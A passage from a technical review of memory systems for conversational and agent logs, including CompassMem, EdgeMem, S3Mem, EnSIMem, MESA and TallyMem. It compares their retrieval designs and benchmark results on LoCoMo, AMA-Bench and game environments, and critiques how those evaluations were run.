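The order of entries in a log shows which step came first but not why each step was taken, and questions about causes were among the hardest for similarity search. CompassMem tries to record the reasons in advance. After it extracts the events of a session, a model looks at all pairs and labels the meaningful ones with a short free-form phrase such as "causal", "motivation", "enablement" or "part of". The prompt asks for specific links and allows the model to skip trivial ones, such as one event simply coming before another. Each link must cite the utterances that support it, which gives the relation a provenance pointer. In the lab log, a "motivation" link could connect heating the flask with fetching the thermometer, so a search that found the storeroom trip could follow the link to its likely reason.

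The program compares each new event with its closest match among the stored events. It merges the two if they are the same occurrence, links them if they are related, and otherwise adds a new node. To answer a question, several model-driven searchers follow the graph's links from different starting points.

With GPT-4o-mini on LoCoMo, CompassMem had an F1 of 52.2, compared with 47.9 for HippoRAG. The gap was widest on questions about time, where CompassMem scored 58.0 and the best rival scored 48.9. That rival was Mem0, which extracts facts from chats. On 298 questions about ten books and film scripts from the NarrativeQA test, CompassMem scored 39.0 and the strongest baseline scored 33.6. Results also improved when a larger model built the graph and smaller ones searched it, so the quality of the model that builds the graph matters separately from the quality of the model that searches it.

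This evaluation favors the system by leaving out LoCoMo's adversarial questions and by instructing the model to make a reasonable guess rather than reply that it lacks the information. Guessing does no harm on a test without unanswerable questions, but an agent that checks its memory before editing a file needs to know when the memory doesn't contain the answer.

AMA-Agent, the memory system that Zhao and colleagues built alongside AMA-Bench, also connects steps by cause and effect. The Generative Semantic Workspace is further from a log. It maintains a model of a situation, including the people in it and their roles, states and places, and reconciles that model with each new passage. StructMem is a lighter system that keeps time-stamped entries about events and the relations between people. It consolidates these entries across events from time to time instead of maintaining a full graph.

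### Does the writer have to be a language model?

*EdgeMem* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gets most of the benefits of structure without using a language model to write anything. It stores every conversation turn word for word. Ordinary language-processing software marks the names and content words in each turn, and the date and session come from the transcript. EdgeMem files each turn under its month, its session, and every name and content word it contains. The paper calls the result a hypergraph, a graph in which one edge can join many items. Here, each month, session, name or content word is an edge. Adding a new turn only attaches it to the relevant edges, so nothing already stored changes.

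For each question, EdgeMem collects up to 18 turns. It finds most of them with a BM25 ranking that combines the relevance of each turn with that of its whole session, and it adds the immediate neighbours of each turn found this way. The rest share a fairly rare name or keyword with the question or, if the question mentions a particular month and year, come from around that date. EdgeMem uses a language model only at the end, to answer the question from the collected turns.

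Cui and colleagues compared EdgeMem with six other memory systems, using the same reader, GPT-4o-mini, and the same answer prompt. On the 1,540 non-adversarial LoCoMo questions, EdgeMem scored 61.0 under a strict model judge and CompassMem came second with 58.7. Under a more lenient judge, they scored 77.9 and 77.0. Given the errors in LoCoMo's answer key, the lead is small enough to ignore. The near tie is notable because writing CompassMem's store took 1.76 million tokens of model input and output, while EdgeMem's took none. EdgeMem also correctly refused 92.6% of the questions with a false premise, against 84.7% for the best of the other systems. On the standard version of LongMemEval, it scored 60.0, just behind the best published baseline at 60.2.

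So for conversations, much of the benefit of event memory may come from indexing by time, session and name, with little need to rewrite the text. This is less clear for agent logs. EdgeMem has no field for state, so the reader must infer that the flask is full and hot. It also adds only the immediate neighbours of the steps the search finds. If the lab steps were part of a much longer log and the search found steps 2, 6 and 10, EdgeMem would add steps 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 but miss step 8.

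Rules could do more with an agent's log than with a chat. An action in a log is usually a tool call with a name and arguments, so a program can fill in the step, the action and the file for "edit config/defaults.json" without a model. It can compute the change of state by comparing the file before and after. The model then only has to fill in the fields that need interpretation, such as the reason for a step. None of the five systems compared below works exactly like this, although the first version of S3Mem comes close with its environment-specific schemas.

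| System | Who writes | What a record contains | How records connect | What happens to the source text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S3Mem (revised) | language model | eight fixed fields | a field for relations | each record points to it |
| SEEM | language model | summary and six fixed fields per event | merged frames, graph of facts | returned to the reader |
| REMem | language model | dated sentence, free-form facts | graph, nothing merged | reader gets gists and facts only |
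| CompassMem | language model | text span, time, summary, people | labelled links, some merging | span stored in the record |
| EdgeMem | rules and small language tools | the turn itself, with names, keywords and date | shared keys | stored and returned word for word |

These systems can't be ranked by scores from different papers. HippoRAG 2 has an F1 of 58.3 on LoCoMo in the SEEM paper and 39.0 in the REMem paper. The two papers used the same 1,986 questions but different models and prompts. CompassMem has an F1 of 52.2 in its own paper and 20.6 in Cui and colleagues' tests, both with GPT-4o-mini as the reader. F1 rewards answers as short as the reference answers, so changing the answer prompt can affect the score more than any change to the memory. Only differences within one paper mean much, and those are usually a few points.

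### What happens after a wrong record

*Structured Episodic Event Memory* lists among its limitations that errors in extraction or merging can permanently corrupt the store. In the lab log, suppose the writer fails to update the place at step 6 and leaves "sink" from step 5. No place is given at step 7, so its record takes "sink" from step 6 and is also wrong. The records now contain only two visits to the lab bench, at steps 2 and 10. A program asked for the agent's location two steps after the second visit will therefore look at step 12, which is the wrong step, and in a longer log it will return whatever location is recorded there.

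Errors in the records most affect questions that depend on many of them, such as the counts that a structured store makes possible. If each record is wrong with probability $\varepsilon$, independently of the others, the probability that all $n$ records needed for a question are correct is $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. With 2% of records wrong, that is 94% for a chain of three steps and 45% for a count over forty. Real errors aren't independent, as the sink example shows, and a count can come out right by luck, but the risk of a wrong answer still grows with the number of records.

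Provenance pointers limit some of this damage. In a simpler error, the record for step 7 has the right place but describes the flask as cold. A search for the heating step still finds the record, and the pointer leads back to the line "heats flask", so the reader can see the contradiction. SEEM's prompt instructs the reader to trust the original passages most, use the frames and facts as hints about where to look, and ignore the frames if they conflict with the passages. The merging prompt also gives the original passages the highest priority. A mistaken merge of steps 6 and 10 would do less harm too, since the combined frame would keep pointers to both lines and the reader would get the two visits back.

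Pointers don't help with the sink error, though. The program opens the records for steps 2 and 10 because their place field matches, then follows the pointers to passages that confirm both, but it never opens the wrong record. Since pointers only help check records the search has found, a system also needs a way to reach the raw text without relying on the faulty field. An ordinary keyword search over the raw log, run alongside the record search, would find "returns to lab bench" at step 6 and expose the problem. EdgeMem already provides a way to reach the raw text because its records are the text.

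Systems that drop the original text can't go back to it to recover what they missed or got wrong. Shu and colleagues found that Mem0 extracted many statements and then itself discarded most of them. On REALTALK, a test made from real people's chats, the open-source version of Mem0 answered 14.3% of questions correctly under a model judge, compared with 65.1% for a model that read the whole conversation. REMem did as well as the full conversation there, but it shows the reader its gists and facts without the messages behind them. In a sample of 100 of REMem's errors on LoCoMo, the largest group (46%) had the wrong value or the wrong referent, such as one of Nate's interests instead of the favourite game. The analysis doesn't separate the writer's mistakes from the reader's, and the reader can't tell them apart without the original messages.

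## How is the evidence for a question chosen?

Event records let a search program match on more than wording. To answer "Where was the agent two steps after its second visit to the lab bench?", the program has to find the second visit, at step 6 of the lab log, and then look at step 8. Su and colleagues call a starting point like step 6 an anchor. An anchor can be a step, one occurrence of an event or a change of state, and S3Mem's search begins by looking for it.

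### Finding the anchor

In the first version of S3Mem, the program turns a question $q$ into five cues:

$$A(q) = (o^*, e^*, f^*, k^*, \Delta^*)$$

Here $o^*$ is the object, $e^*$ the event, $f^*$ the requested field, $k^*$ the occurrence (first, second, last) and $\Delta^*$ the time offset. The lab question gives (lab bench, visit, place, second, +2). Many questions fill only some of the five. In "What did the agent do at step 7?", the anchor is given directly as a step number. In "Where was the agent after it got the thermometer?", the anchor is a change of state, because the agent gains an item.

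Hand-written rules and templates extract the cues, so a person can trace a mistake to a particular rule. But these rules work best on the wordings their writers expected. For example, "Where did the agent go soon after it came back to the bench?" means almost the same thing as a question that gives numbers for the visit and the offset, but it contains neither number.

The search then has two stages. An ordinary text search, by keyword or embedding, collects candidate records. The program adds records that fit the anchor and ranks every record $m$ by

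$$\text{score}(m) = \text{similarity}(m) + \lambda_a \cdot \text{anchor}(m) + \lambda_c \cdot \text{chain}(m)$$

The first term is the usual similarity between the record and the question. The second is high for a record that matches the cues, and the third is high for a record that helps connect the anchor to the answer. The weights $\lambda_a$ and $\lambda_c$ set how much the second and third terms count. Su and colleagues present the formula as a description of their ranking policy and don't give one set of numbers for all environments, so the scores below are invented and both weights are set to 1.

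| Step | Text similarity | Anchor match | Chain support | Total (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, returns to lab bench | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.8 |
| 8, goes to storeroom | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2, lab bench | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 10, returns to lab bench | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 7, heats flask | 0.2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The full score ranks steps 6 and 8 highest instead of the three visits, and those two records are enough to answer the question.

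The evidence chain given earlier also included step 2, the first visit, which shows that step 6 is the second. Here the program has already counted the visits to give step 6 its anchor score, and the reader has to trust that count. The count is right only if the program has every earlier visit. If step 2 were missing from the candidates, the program would take step 10 for the second visit and pass on a coherent pair of records about the wrong moment.

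The ranking is also sensitive to the weights. With a chain weight below 0.7, step 8 would drop behind steps 2 and 10.

### Packing the evidence

S3Mem then decides how many of the ranked records the reader gets. It sets a budget of $B$ tokens and looks for the best set of records $\mathcal{E}$, out of the candidates $C_q$, that fits:

$$\max_{\mathcal{E}\subseteq C_q} F(\mathcal{E};q)\quad\text{such that}\quad \text{TokenCost}(\mathcal{E})\le B$$

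$F$ is higher for sets that contain the anchor and the few steps needed around it, and lower for sets with redundant records. The number of possible sets doubles with each extra candidate, so the program doesn't compare them all. It goes down the ranked list and adds a record only in one of three cases:

- the record is itself an anchor;
- it belongs to the smallest neighbourhood that a time offset or a change linked to the anchor requires;
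- it supplies a necessary change of state that the chosen records don't cover yet.

Anchors have first claim on the budget, then neighbours, then missing changes of state.

For the lab question, the program selects steps 6 and 8 and skips steps 2 and 10, which resemble the question but add nothing to the chain. Step 7 lies between the anchor and the answer, but the reader doesn't need it because the records have step numbers. The third case matters for a question like "What state is the flask in after step 7?" If the record for step 7 contains only the flask's change from cold to hot, the program has to add step 5, where the agent filled the flask.

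Records are short, so the token budget can be small. In an example from Su and colleagues, single records take up between 29 and 109 tokens. But such a small selection gives the reader little to check it against. A pack built around the wrong visit looks complete, while a similarity search that returns all three visits at least shows that there were several. Su and colleagues list two related failures, in which the program selects too little evidence or finds the right anchor but misses a step that the answer needs.

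### From rules to a trained router

The revised version of S3Mem replaces the rules with a router, a small trained model that scores records. It estimates three probabilities. The support probability $p_{\text{sup}}(m_i \mid q)$ is the chance that a record contains evidence for the answer. The anchor probability $p_{\text{anc}}(m_i \mid q)$ is the chance that the record is what the question refers to. The edge probability $p_{\text{edge}}(m_i, m_j \mid q)$ is the chance that two records belong together, one as the anchor and the other as its support. Each comes from a simple weighted sum, for example

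$$p_{\text{sup}}(m_i \mid q) = \sigma\!\left(w_s^\top \phi(q,m_i) + b_s\right)$$

where $\phi$ lists features of the question and the record, $w_s$ and $b_s$ are the trained weights, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The features include shared words, the record's rank in the first search, its step number, its place and its objects. For pairs, they include the distance in time, the order, and whether the two records share a place, an object or a type of event. The support and anchor scorers have 1,711 nonzero weights each and the edge scorer has 784, so the router is tiny next to any language model.

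A fixed procedure then selects and orders the evidence. For a simple question, it takes one or a few records with high support. For a question that needs several steps, it starts from a record with a high anchor probability and follows the strongest links. It sorts records by time for questions about time, and puts causes before effects for questions about causes. For counting questions, it can keep repeated events separate.

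Su and colleagues trained the router on 2,868 examples built from episodes in four simulated environments: Crafter, Jericho, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld, which sets science tasks in a text world. GPT-5 helped produce questions about finished episodes, along with their answers and the steps that serve as evidence. The support labels came from the evidence steps, the anchor labels from details of the question, and the edge labels from the order of the evidence.

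One question is how many times the agent executed "mix picture" between steps 1 and 39. Steps 3 and 4 are the evidence, and each is also an anchor. The router learns from step 5, "mix door to kitchen", as an example of a wrong answer. Step 5 is a different action but has the same verb, place and visible objects as steps 3 and 4, so it would be hard for a similarity search to reject.

The router's training labels come from a model's annotations, which limits how far the training can be trusted. Su and colleagues also count 1,086 labelled examples in a file derived from EMemBench, a test of memory for game episodes that they later use to evaluate S3Mem. They state that the training data are separate from the test questions, but the shared source makes a good result on EMemBench weaker evidence that the router works on new kinds of history.

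The router also seems less suited to the lab question than the rules were. None of the features Su and colleagues list shows whether a visit was the first, second or third, so steps 2, 6 and 10 differ mainly in their position in the log. A weighted sum would probably not rank the second visit highest reliably. It would be sensible to pass all three visits to the reader in order, along with step 8, and let the reader count.

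### Records as an index to the original text

S3Mem gives its reader the selected records, so a mistake in a record can reach the reader as evidence. *EnSIMem* (Meng, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses records only to find the right part of the history, then gives the reader the original turns.

A model cuts each conversation into episodes, starting a new one only when the topic changes for good. For each episode, it writes index entries that each contain an entity, its type, and property-value pairs. "Took a helicopter to Chicago" gives two pairs, a destination (Chicago) and a means of transport (helicopter), while "traveled to Chicago" gives only the first. Because both sentences share the destination pair, a question about the trip can match both. Each entry points to its episode and to the turns that support it.

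When a question arrives, a model lists the evidence that an answer would need and decides whether the question asks for a single fact, a comparison of times, a combination of facts or a total. The program looks up matching entries and adds the results of an embedding search in case the wording differs. It stops when it has found evidence for every item on the list. For example, if the question is "What do Melanie's children like?" and the conversation mentions nature in one episode and dinosaurs in another, a search that stops at the first good match finds only half the answer.

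On a subset of LoCoMo, lookup by entity, type and property scored 96.59%, and ranking whole episodes by similarity scored 86.36%. All percentages reported for this subset are multiples of 1/88, which suggests that it has 88 questions. If so, lookup has a clear lead, with 85 correct answers to 76. Other comparisons on the subset are closer. Always retrieving eight episodes scored 95.45%, which would be one fewer correct answer than the version that adjusts the number of episodes to the question.

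The score also depends on how general the property names are. Very specific names scored 92.05%, because different wordings of the same thing did not match, and very general ones scored 90.91%, because different events were grouped under one name.

EnSIMem scored 90.6% on the full test, excluding the adversarial questions. Meng and colleagues compare this with 82.5% for a reader given the whole conversation, a figure they took from another paper. EnSIMem took 14.4 seconds per question, including 10.3 for planning, and gave the reader 7,470 tokens on average. That is nearly half of an average LoCoMo conversation, so EnSIMem is far less selective than S3Mem.

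Meng and colleagues tested it only on conversations. On the lab log, showing whole episodes would help with offsets, because an episode that contained step 6 would probably also contain step 8. The reader would still have to count visits.

### Choosing the kind of memory

S3Mem and EnSIMem each build one kind of record and search it. *MESA* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps the same history in five forms and chooses which to read for each question. The five forms are a summary, a store of entries organised by time, a knowledge graph, an embedding index, and the raw steps with keyword search.

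Five stores allow $2^5 - 1 = 31$ combinations, which were all tested on AMA-Bench, the test built on agent logs. For most kinds of question, the best combination used two to four stores. The best combination depended on the domain and on what the question asked for.

MESA therefore uses a selector, a short program of rules that a language model writes and improves by trial and error. The search starts from a policy that reads all five stores. In each of 30 rounds, the model proposes three new policies. One builds on a type of change that has worked before, one tries a type that has had few attempts, and one tries to fix a recurring error. To rate each type of change $a$, the program uses an upper confidence bound:

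$$\text{UCB}(a) = \bar{J}(a) + \beta\sqrt{\frac{\log(N+2)}{n_a+1}}$$

$\bar{J}(a)$ is the average score of the policies produced by that type of change, $n_a$ is how many of them the program has evaluated, $N$ is the total evaluated across all types, and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus for types tried less often. Each policy's score is its accuracy on a set of validation questions minus a penalty for evidence tokens.

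The resulting rules are simple. One version reads the summary, the time store and the raw steps for questions about databases. For questions about relations between things, it reads the graph instead of the raw steps.

| What the reader receives (Qwen3-32B, AMA-Bench) | Evidence tokens per question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 5,700 | 57.7% |
| One store, chosen for each question | 6,800 | 57.0% |
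| Several stores, chosen by a model without training | 11,200 | 61.4% |
| Several stores, chosen by MESA | 11,000 | 65.1% |
| All five stores | 18,700 | 63.7% |

MESA's most reliable gain is that it used 41% fewer tokens than reading everything. Its 1.4-point lead in accuracy is small, since scores varied by about one point between random splits of the data. Choosing the single best store for each question did no better than always reading the summary, which supports the idea that the stores complement each other.

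The selector may have an advantage that a working agent would lack, because real questions don't come with the labels it can use. It can use a question's domain and type, and some of the rules it arrived at refer to AMA-Bench's own categories, such as "recall" and "causal inference".

MESA also leaves the search inside each store unchanged. It can select the raw steps for a question, but it then picks steps from them by ordinary keyword search, which handles the lab question badly.

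### Questions that need a calculation

For some questions, finding all the evidence is only half the work. Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute*, gave Qwen3-32B all 150 steps of a trajectory and asked how often each kind of action occurred. It got five of the eight totals wrong. They describe the correct answer to such a question as

$$y^* = g(S^*(q)),\qquad S^*(q)=\{\,i \text{ in scope} : \phi_q(\text{step } i)=1\,\}$$

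where the scope is the range of steps that the question covers, $\phi_q$ tests whether a step is an event of the right kind, and $g$ counts, groups, orders or lists the matching steps. The size of $S^*$ is the question's aggregation load. "How many times did the agent visit the lab bench?" has a load of three in the ten-step log, and a similar question about a real trajectory can have a load above a hundred.

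Accuracy falls as the answer involves more events, even when the whole trajectory fits in the reader's context. On 20 trajectories that fitted in full, the reader's accuracy on the same counting question was 100% when the answer averaged 14 events and 80% when it averaged 53. All five models that Yang and colleagues used as readers have open weights, so it is unclear how the leading closed models would do.

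Their first system, Trajectory Memory, only addresses access to the evidence. It stores every step word for word and uses no model for writing or search. It uses the steps named in the question and the steps that the best keyword matches come from as anchors. It fills a budget of 26,000 tokens with the named steps first, then the steps nearest to an anchor, and shows them in their original order. This is close to S3Mem's packing order, but it uses raw text and a much larger budget. On AMA-Bench, it scored 69.8% with Qwen3-32B, and the long-context baseline scored 65.0%.

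TallyMem adds a ledger, a table with one row for each step. A program fills in the mechanical fields, such as the tool and what changed in its parameters since the last similar call. A model that hasn't seen the questions adds the objects involved, the outcome and any changes of state. It must support each outcome with a quotation from the log, and the program checks that the quotation occurs there. A step with uncertain annotations keeps its row, but a count can still miss it if the fields it uses are empty or wrong.

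When a question arrives, a model writes a small query, and a fixed program runs it over the whole ledger. For the visits to the lab bench, the query and its result might look like this:

```
scope       all steps
events      action: go or return; target: lab bench
operation   count
result      3  (steps 2, 6, 10)
```

The program adds the result and the step numbers to the text that Trajectory Memory would show. The model decides what to count but does not do the counting. The result can still be wrong. Step 2 of the log reads only "lab bench", so if the ledger has no action for that step, the count is two.

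TallyMem can count, list and group events, find the first or last one, and give a timeline for an object. It has no operation that finds the second occurrence and then moves two steps forward. For the original lab question, it could list the visits, but the reader would have to do the rest, whereas S3Mem's five cues describe that question exactly.

TallyMem also discards any query that matches nothing, because an empty result often means a badly chosen filter. As a result, it computes no answer when the true count is zero.

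### Why the gains differ so much

Yang and colleagues tested Trajectory Memory and TallyMem on 776 questions from MINTEval about the commit histories of 99 software repositories not used in development. With Qwen3-32B as the reader, exact match rose from 35.2% with Trajectory Memory to 49.0% with TallyMem. With two other readers, it rose by 12.8 and 13.9 points. On the 2,496 questions of AMA-Bench, where a model judges the answers, accuracy rose only from 69.8% to 71.1%.

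Most AMA-Bench questions don't involve large counts, which explains much of the difference. On this benchmark, TallyMem adds its computed result only if the query matches more than 15 events, which happened for 212 of the 2,496 questions (8.5%). Accuracy on those questions rose from 43.9% to 59.4%, a gain of 33 correct answers, equal to 1.3 percentage points across the full test.

The threshold exists because computed results can also mislead. Queries produced results for another 592 questions with smaller loads, and adding them lowered accuracy on these questions from 74.3% to 71.5%. A reader can usually handle a few events by itself, and a slightly wrong query gives it a wrong number that looks reliable.

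On MINTEval, the ledger also supplied evidence that the reader had lacked, which accounts for part of the 13.8-point gain. Trajectory Memory scored below the long-context baseline (39.2%) because its budget left out commits that the questions needed, sometimes even when only a few events were involved. The ledger covers every commit. It was also easier to build accurately, because a program extracted the added, deleted and renamed files and the new assignments directly from the code changes, without model annotations.

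The small gain on AMA-Bench is also uncertain. Half of the benchmark's trajectories were used to develop the system. On the other half, with a newer reader, Qwen3.6-27B, the gain was 0.1 points (95% interval −0.7 to 1.0).

Yang and colleagues tested counting more directly, using a script that generated 645 questions from household and software trajectories and took the answers from the raw log. TallyMem scored 93.8% and Trajectory Memory 82.8%. Much of the gap came from the wording of the questions, because Trajectory Memory has a built-in counter that runs when a question contains "how many times". When the script asked "how often" instead, Trajectory Memory's accuracy on questions about one kind of action fell from 100% to 46.7% on household trajectories and from 97.2% to 8.3% on software trajectories. TallyMem's accuracy hardly changed, because it uses a model to interpret the question.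 Hand-written rules for finding anchors, like those in the first version of S3Mem, could also fail when a question is reworded.

The model's annotations in the ledger seem to matter less than the counting. On AMA-Bench, a ledger with only the program's fields scored 70.8% and the full ledger scored 70.4%, when both versions added every result they computed. The full ledger was slightly ahead, with 66.0% against 64.6%, on a set of 630 questions chosen because they ask for counts, changes or lists. For agent logs, then, rules can write much of the ledger.

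Deciding which events a question refers to remains difficult. Yang and colleagues examined 148 answers, from a set of 630 questions, that were marked wrong although TallyMem had supplied a computed result. In 42 cases, the answer agreed with the log, and the answer key or the judge was wrong. Of the 104 clear errors, 51 came from a badly specified query, 21 from the ledger, 21 from the reader, and 11 from results that covered only part of the question.

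Many of the query errors come from small misunderstandings. A filter for "drawer 1" also matches "drawer 10". For a question about actions on an object, the answer key counts only opening and closing it, while the query counts every step that mentions it. In 26 of the 51 cases, the query was based on a defensible interpretation of the question that differed from the one used in the answer key.

When the model could write any Python code over the same ledger and log, it scored 62.1%, about the same as Trajectory Memory alone. The fixed queries are also easier to check because each result comes with its filters and step numbers, so a user who doubts a count of drawer openings can see that it includes drawer 10.

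## How much did events and anchors gain in the S3Mem experiments?

In May 2026, Su and colleagues tested the first version of S3Mem. It answered far more questions correctly than plain RAG and slightly more than a graph-based memory, with about a tenth of the graph memory's evidence tokens. Their controls suggest that the small lead over graph memory came from a wider search. Many of the test questions referred to a particular step, occurrence or change of state, and S3Mem's gains should depend on how common such questions are, just as TallyMem gained most on tests with many large counts. The accuracy figures also may not carry over to real agents, because the program that wrote the answers wasn't a language model.

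### The tests of the first version

The questions are about finished episodes in four simulated environments: 1,895 about the survival game Crafter, 402 about the Jericho text adventures, 329 about ALFWorld's household tasks and 242 about ScienceWorld's science tasks. Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open model that can read images, played the Crafter episodes, and GPT-5.4 played the Jericho ones. A program that picks random valid actions produced the ScienceWorld logs, and a hand-coded expert produced the ALFWorld logs. Only the Crafter and Jericho questions therefore test memory of what a language-model agent did. The Crafter questions cover only the first 50 steps of an episode, which is short for a test of long-term memory.

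Within each environment, every method used the same logs and passed its evidence to the same answering program. The main comparison has four methods. One has no memory and passes on only the current observation. Plain RAG passes on text chunks, a graph memory searches a network of nodes and edges built from the log, and S3Mem passes on its selected records.

Su and colleagues also built three baselines modelled on published systems: A-MEM, which links notes; MemoryOS, which manages memory in levels as an operating system does; and LightMem, which tries to build its store using few resources. The baselines keep each system's way of organising memories but do not use S3Mem's anchor search or packing. The original software may perform differently from these versions. The three baselines beat plain RAG in several settings, but none had as good a combination of accuracy and token use as S3Mem.

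An answer counts as correct only if it matches the key exactly, which is reasonable here because most answers are short, such as a step number, a place or a count.

| Method | Crafter, correct | Crafter, evidence tokens | Jericho, correct | Jericho, evidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain RAG | 61.6% | 582 | 69.9% | 824 |
| Graph memory | 69.9% | 1,679 | 88.8% | 1,729 |
| S3Mem | 72.0% | 141 | 93.0% | 174 |
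| S3Mem with a narrower search | 69.9% | 138 | 88.8% | 166 |
| S3Mem without anchors | 62.0% | 134 | 80.8% | 168 |

S3Mem beat plain RAG by 10 points on Crafter and 23 on Jericho. Its lead over graph memory was smaller, at 40 questions out of 1,895 on Crafter and 17 out of 402 on Jericho. On ScienceWorld, S3Mem and graph memory were about equally accurate, both near the maximum, but S3Mem used far fewer tokens. On ALFWorld, S3Mem was more accurate and also used fewer tokens.

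### What each part contributes

To test the records themselves, Su and colleagues kept the rest of the system fixed and changed only what the writer stored.

| What the store contains | Crafter | Jericho | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full records | 72.5% | 93.0% | 99.6% | 92.3% |
| Events only | 47.6% | 54.0% | 41.2% | 40.6% |
| Objects only | 60.5% | 50.7% | 49.5% | 40.6% |
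| Plain text chunks | 52.8% | 67.9% | 60.9% | 56.7% |

Full records scored highest by a wide margin everywhere. However, S3Mem's search looks for anchors in the fields, so leaving those fields out hurts the search as well as the reader. The plain chunks in this test scored 52.8% on Crafter, while ordinary RAG, which also stores plain chunks but uses its own search, scored 61.6%. Some of the gap between full records and plain chunks therefore arises because S3Mem's search can't work properly on plain text.

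Removing anchors lowered S3Mem's score by 10 points on Crafter and 12 on Jericho. This put it below graph memory in both games and about level with plain RAG on Crafter.

S3Mem's accuracy lead over graph memory disappears when its search is narrower. In the main results, its first text search collected 32 candidate records on Crafter and 24 on Jericho, while several baselines used 16. When S3Mem also used 16, it scored 69.92% on Crafter and 88.81% on Jericho, exactly the same as graph memory. The two methods' stores are also the same size, at 782 KB per Crafter episode and 237 KB per Jericho episode. They probably search the same stored data and produce much the same answers when given the same number of candidates. If so, S3Mem's extra accuracy comes from considering more candidates, and its packing accounts for the saving in tokens.

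Su and colleagues disclose this mismatch and say their main table compares each method at its best tested setting. That is a fair way to compare complete systems, but tuning can easily produce a two-point gap. When they later tried a few more search settings on Crafter, S3Mem's score rose from 72.5% to 74.4%, a gain nearly as large as its 2.1-point lead over graph memory.

Accuracy stayed exactly the same when the amount of evidence changed. Tightening the budget cut the average to 92 tokens on Crafter and 103 on Jericho, while turning off compression raised it to about 2,600 and 2,500. A language model reading 18 times as much text would normally change at least a few of its answers, so the result is probably due to how the answering program works.

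### Showing more history, or compressing it

S3Mem was less accurate than using the full history. Averaged over all question types, the full history gave 77.8% accuracy on Crafter and 99.8% on Jericho, 6 and 7 points more than S3Mem. Su and colleagues accept this and claim only that S3Mem offers the better trade-off between accuracy and token use.

Summaries did much worse, scoring 44.7% on Crafter and 25.1% on Jericho. Even the Jericho score overstates how well they worked, because 60 of the roughly 101 correct answers were to adversarial questions, where the correct reply is that the log doesn't contain the answer. A summary that has lost the relevant event will often lead to that reply. Summaries led to correct answers on 4 of the 80 multi-hop questions.

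S3Mem uses few tokens, so Su and colleagues tested whether shortening the evidence was enough to match its accuracy. They used a general text compressor that could filter, group, truncate and remove duplicates but could not use event fields or anchors. It cut graph memory's evidence on Jericho from 1,735 tokens to 167, and accuracy fell from 89.1% to 28.6%. S3Mem, with 165 tokens, scored 95.0% in the same test. On Crafter, the compressed graph memory scored 55.1% and S3Mem 72.5%, with similar token counts.

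The losses were greatest on questions that ask what happened a given number of steps before or after an event. Graph memory answered all 80 of these questions in Jericho correctly with its full evidence, but only 3 with the compressed version. One of the questions asks what the agent did one step after the first event involving a rod. The compressed evidence still mentioned the rod but left out the step that followed.

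S3Mem also answered all 80 questions correctly, which shows that it can keep the right pair of steps in very little space. But graph memory already had a perfect score, so anchors added no accuracy over it on the type of question that suits them best. Among the other hard types in Jericho, S3Mem's largest lead was on questions about acquiring items, where it answered 18 of 20 correctly and graph memory answered 13.

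The compressor was a weak baseline. Removing duplicates is a bad idea for a log in which repeated events matter, and truncation can cut off the step a question asks about. A fixed answering program may also fail on shortened text that a language model would still understand. The format matters to some extent, because S3Mem scored 95.0% on Jericho in this test and 93.0% in the main one. Su and colleagues attribute such differences to exporting all the evidence in a common format. The difference between the two scores is 8 correct answers, about half of S3Mem's 17-question lead over graph memory in the main results.

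### Logs from four other players

S3Mem might also have suited the way the one small model played Crafter, so Su and colleagues had four other models play the game under matched conditions: Qwen3-VL-235B, GPT-5.4, GLM-4.6V and Doubao-1.5-Vision-Pro. The same program then answered questions about each set of logs.

| Method | Average correct | Lowest to highest | Evidence tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
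| S3Mem | 59.3% | 54.4–61.8% | 149 |
| Graph memory | 57.4% | 53.6–60.7% | 1,920 |
| LightMem-style | 56.4% | 53.8–62.0% | 112 |
| A-MEM-style | 52.7% | 46.4–58.4% | 143 |
| MemoryOS-style | 51.2% | 48.4–53.7% | 144 |
| Plain RAG | 46.4% | 42.6–49.6% | 788 |
| No memory | 32.3% | 31.1–32.8% | 463 |

S3Mem beat graph memory on all four sets of logs, by between 0.8 and 3.6 points. This consistency is some evidence of a real difference, but the main results suggest that the gain could again come from the wider search. The LightMem-style baseline beat S3Mem on two of the four sets, by 0.3 and 1.1 points, with a quarter fewer tokens and no anchor search. So on Crafter, anchors have only a small advantage over a memory that uses few tokens and compresses well.

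The score without any memory was 32%, so about a third of these questions can be answered from the current observation or by a default reply. The useful comparison between methods is therefore on the remaining two thirds.

### The program that wrote the answers

All these scores come from what Su and colleagues call a heuristic answer layer, a program of hand-written rules that answered a Jericho question in about 20 milliseconds and a Crafter question in about 56. The program didn't need to interpret the evidence as a language model would. According to the paper's appendix, it also used raw traces of the log stored in the records' metadata. If so, the evidence token counts leave out some of what the program used, which would explain why accuracy was the same with 92 tokens as with 2,600.

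Su and colleagues tried two replacements for this program. The first was a generic version with very little built-in knowledge of the tasks, and with it all the memory methods fell to about the same low accuracy. S3Mem's advantage therefore depended on a program that could use the evidence. The result doesn't show that the methods would be equally accurate with a good language model as the reader, because the generic version was a poor reader.

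The second replacement was an executor, which converts the question into a small program and runs it over the trajectory, much as TallyMem runs a query over its ledger. With the executor, the methods ranked in a different order. Su and colleagues conclude that they can't claim S3Mem has an advantage under every method of answering.

The executor can also answer some of the questions mechanically. In a side experiment, a trained parser wrote programs for questions it had not seen in training. Running them correctly answered 90.3% of questions about totals, 91.0% of those about the interval between two events, and 87.7% of those about a step offset. Even the correct programs answered only 91.9% of the offset questions correctly. When a question can be translated into a program this reliably, running the program over the log is a strong alternative to choosing a few records for a reader.

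In *Never Look Back* (2026), a study of video memory, changing the reader changed which record scored higher. The study compares a ledger of objects and events with captions from a system called ReMEmbR, both made from the same first-person video. When each record was used with its own system's reader, the captions scored 41.1% and the ledger 39.9%, but the captions had a language-model agent that queried them repeatedly, while the ledger had a simpler reader that answered in a single pass. When both records had the single-pass reader, the ledger led by 39.9% to 36.0%, and when both had the querying agent, it led by 41.9% to 41.1%. Answering with no record scored 33.2%. Su and colleagues avoided this difference in readers by giving every method the same answering program, but the program they chose suited some kinds of evidence better than others.

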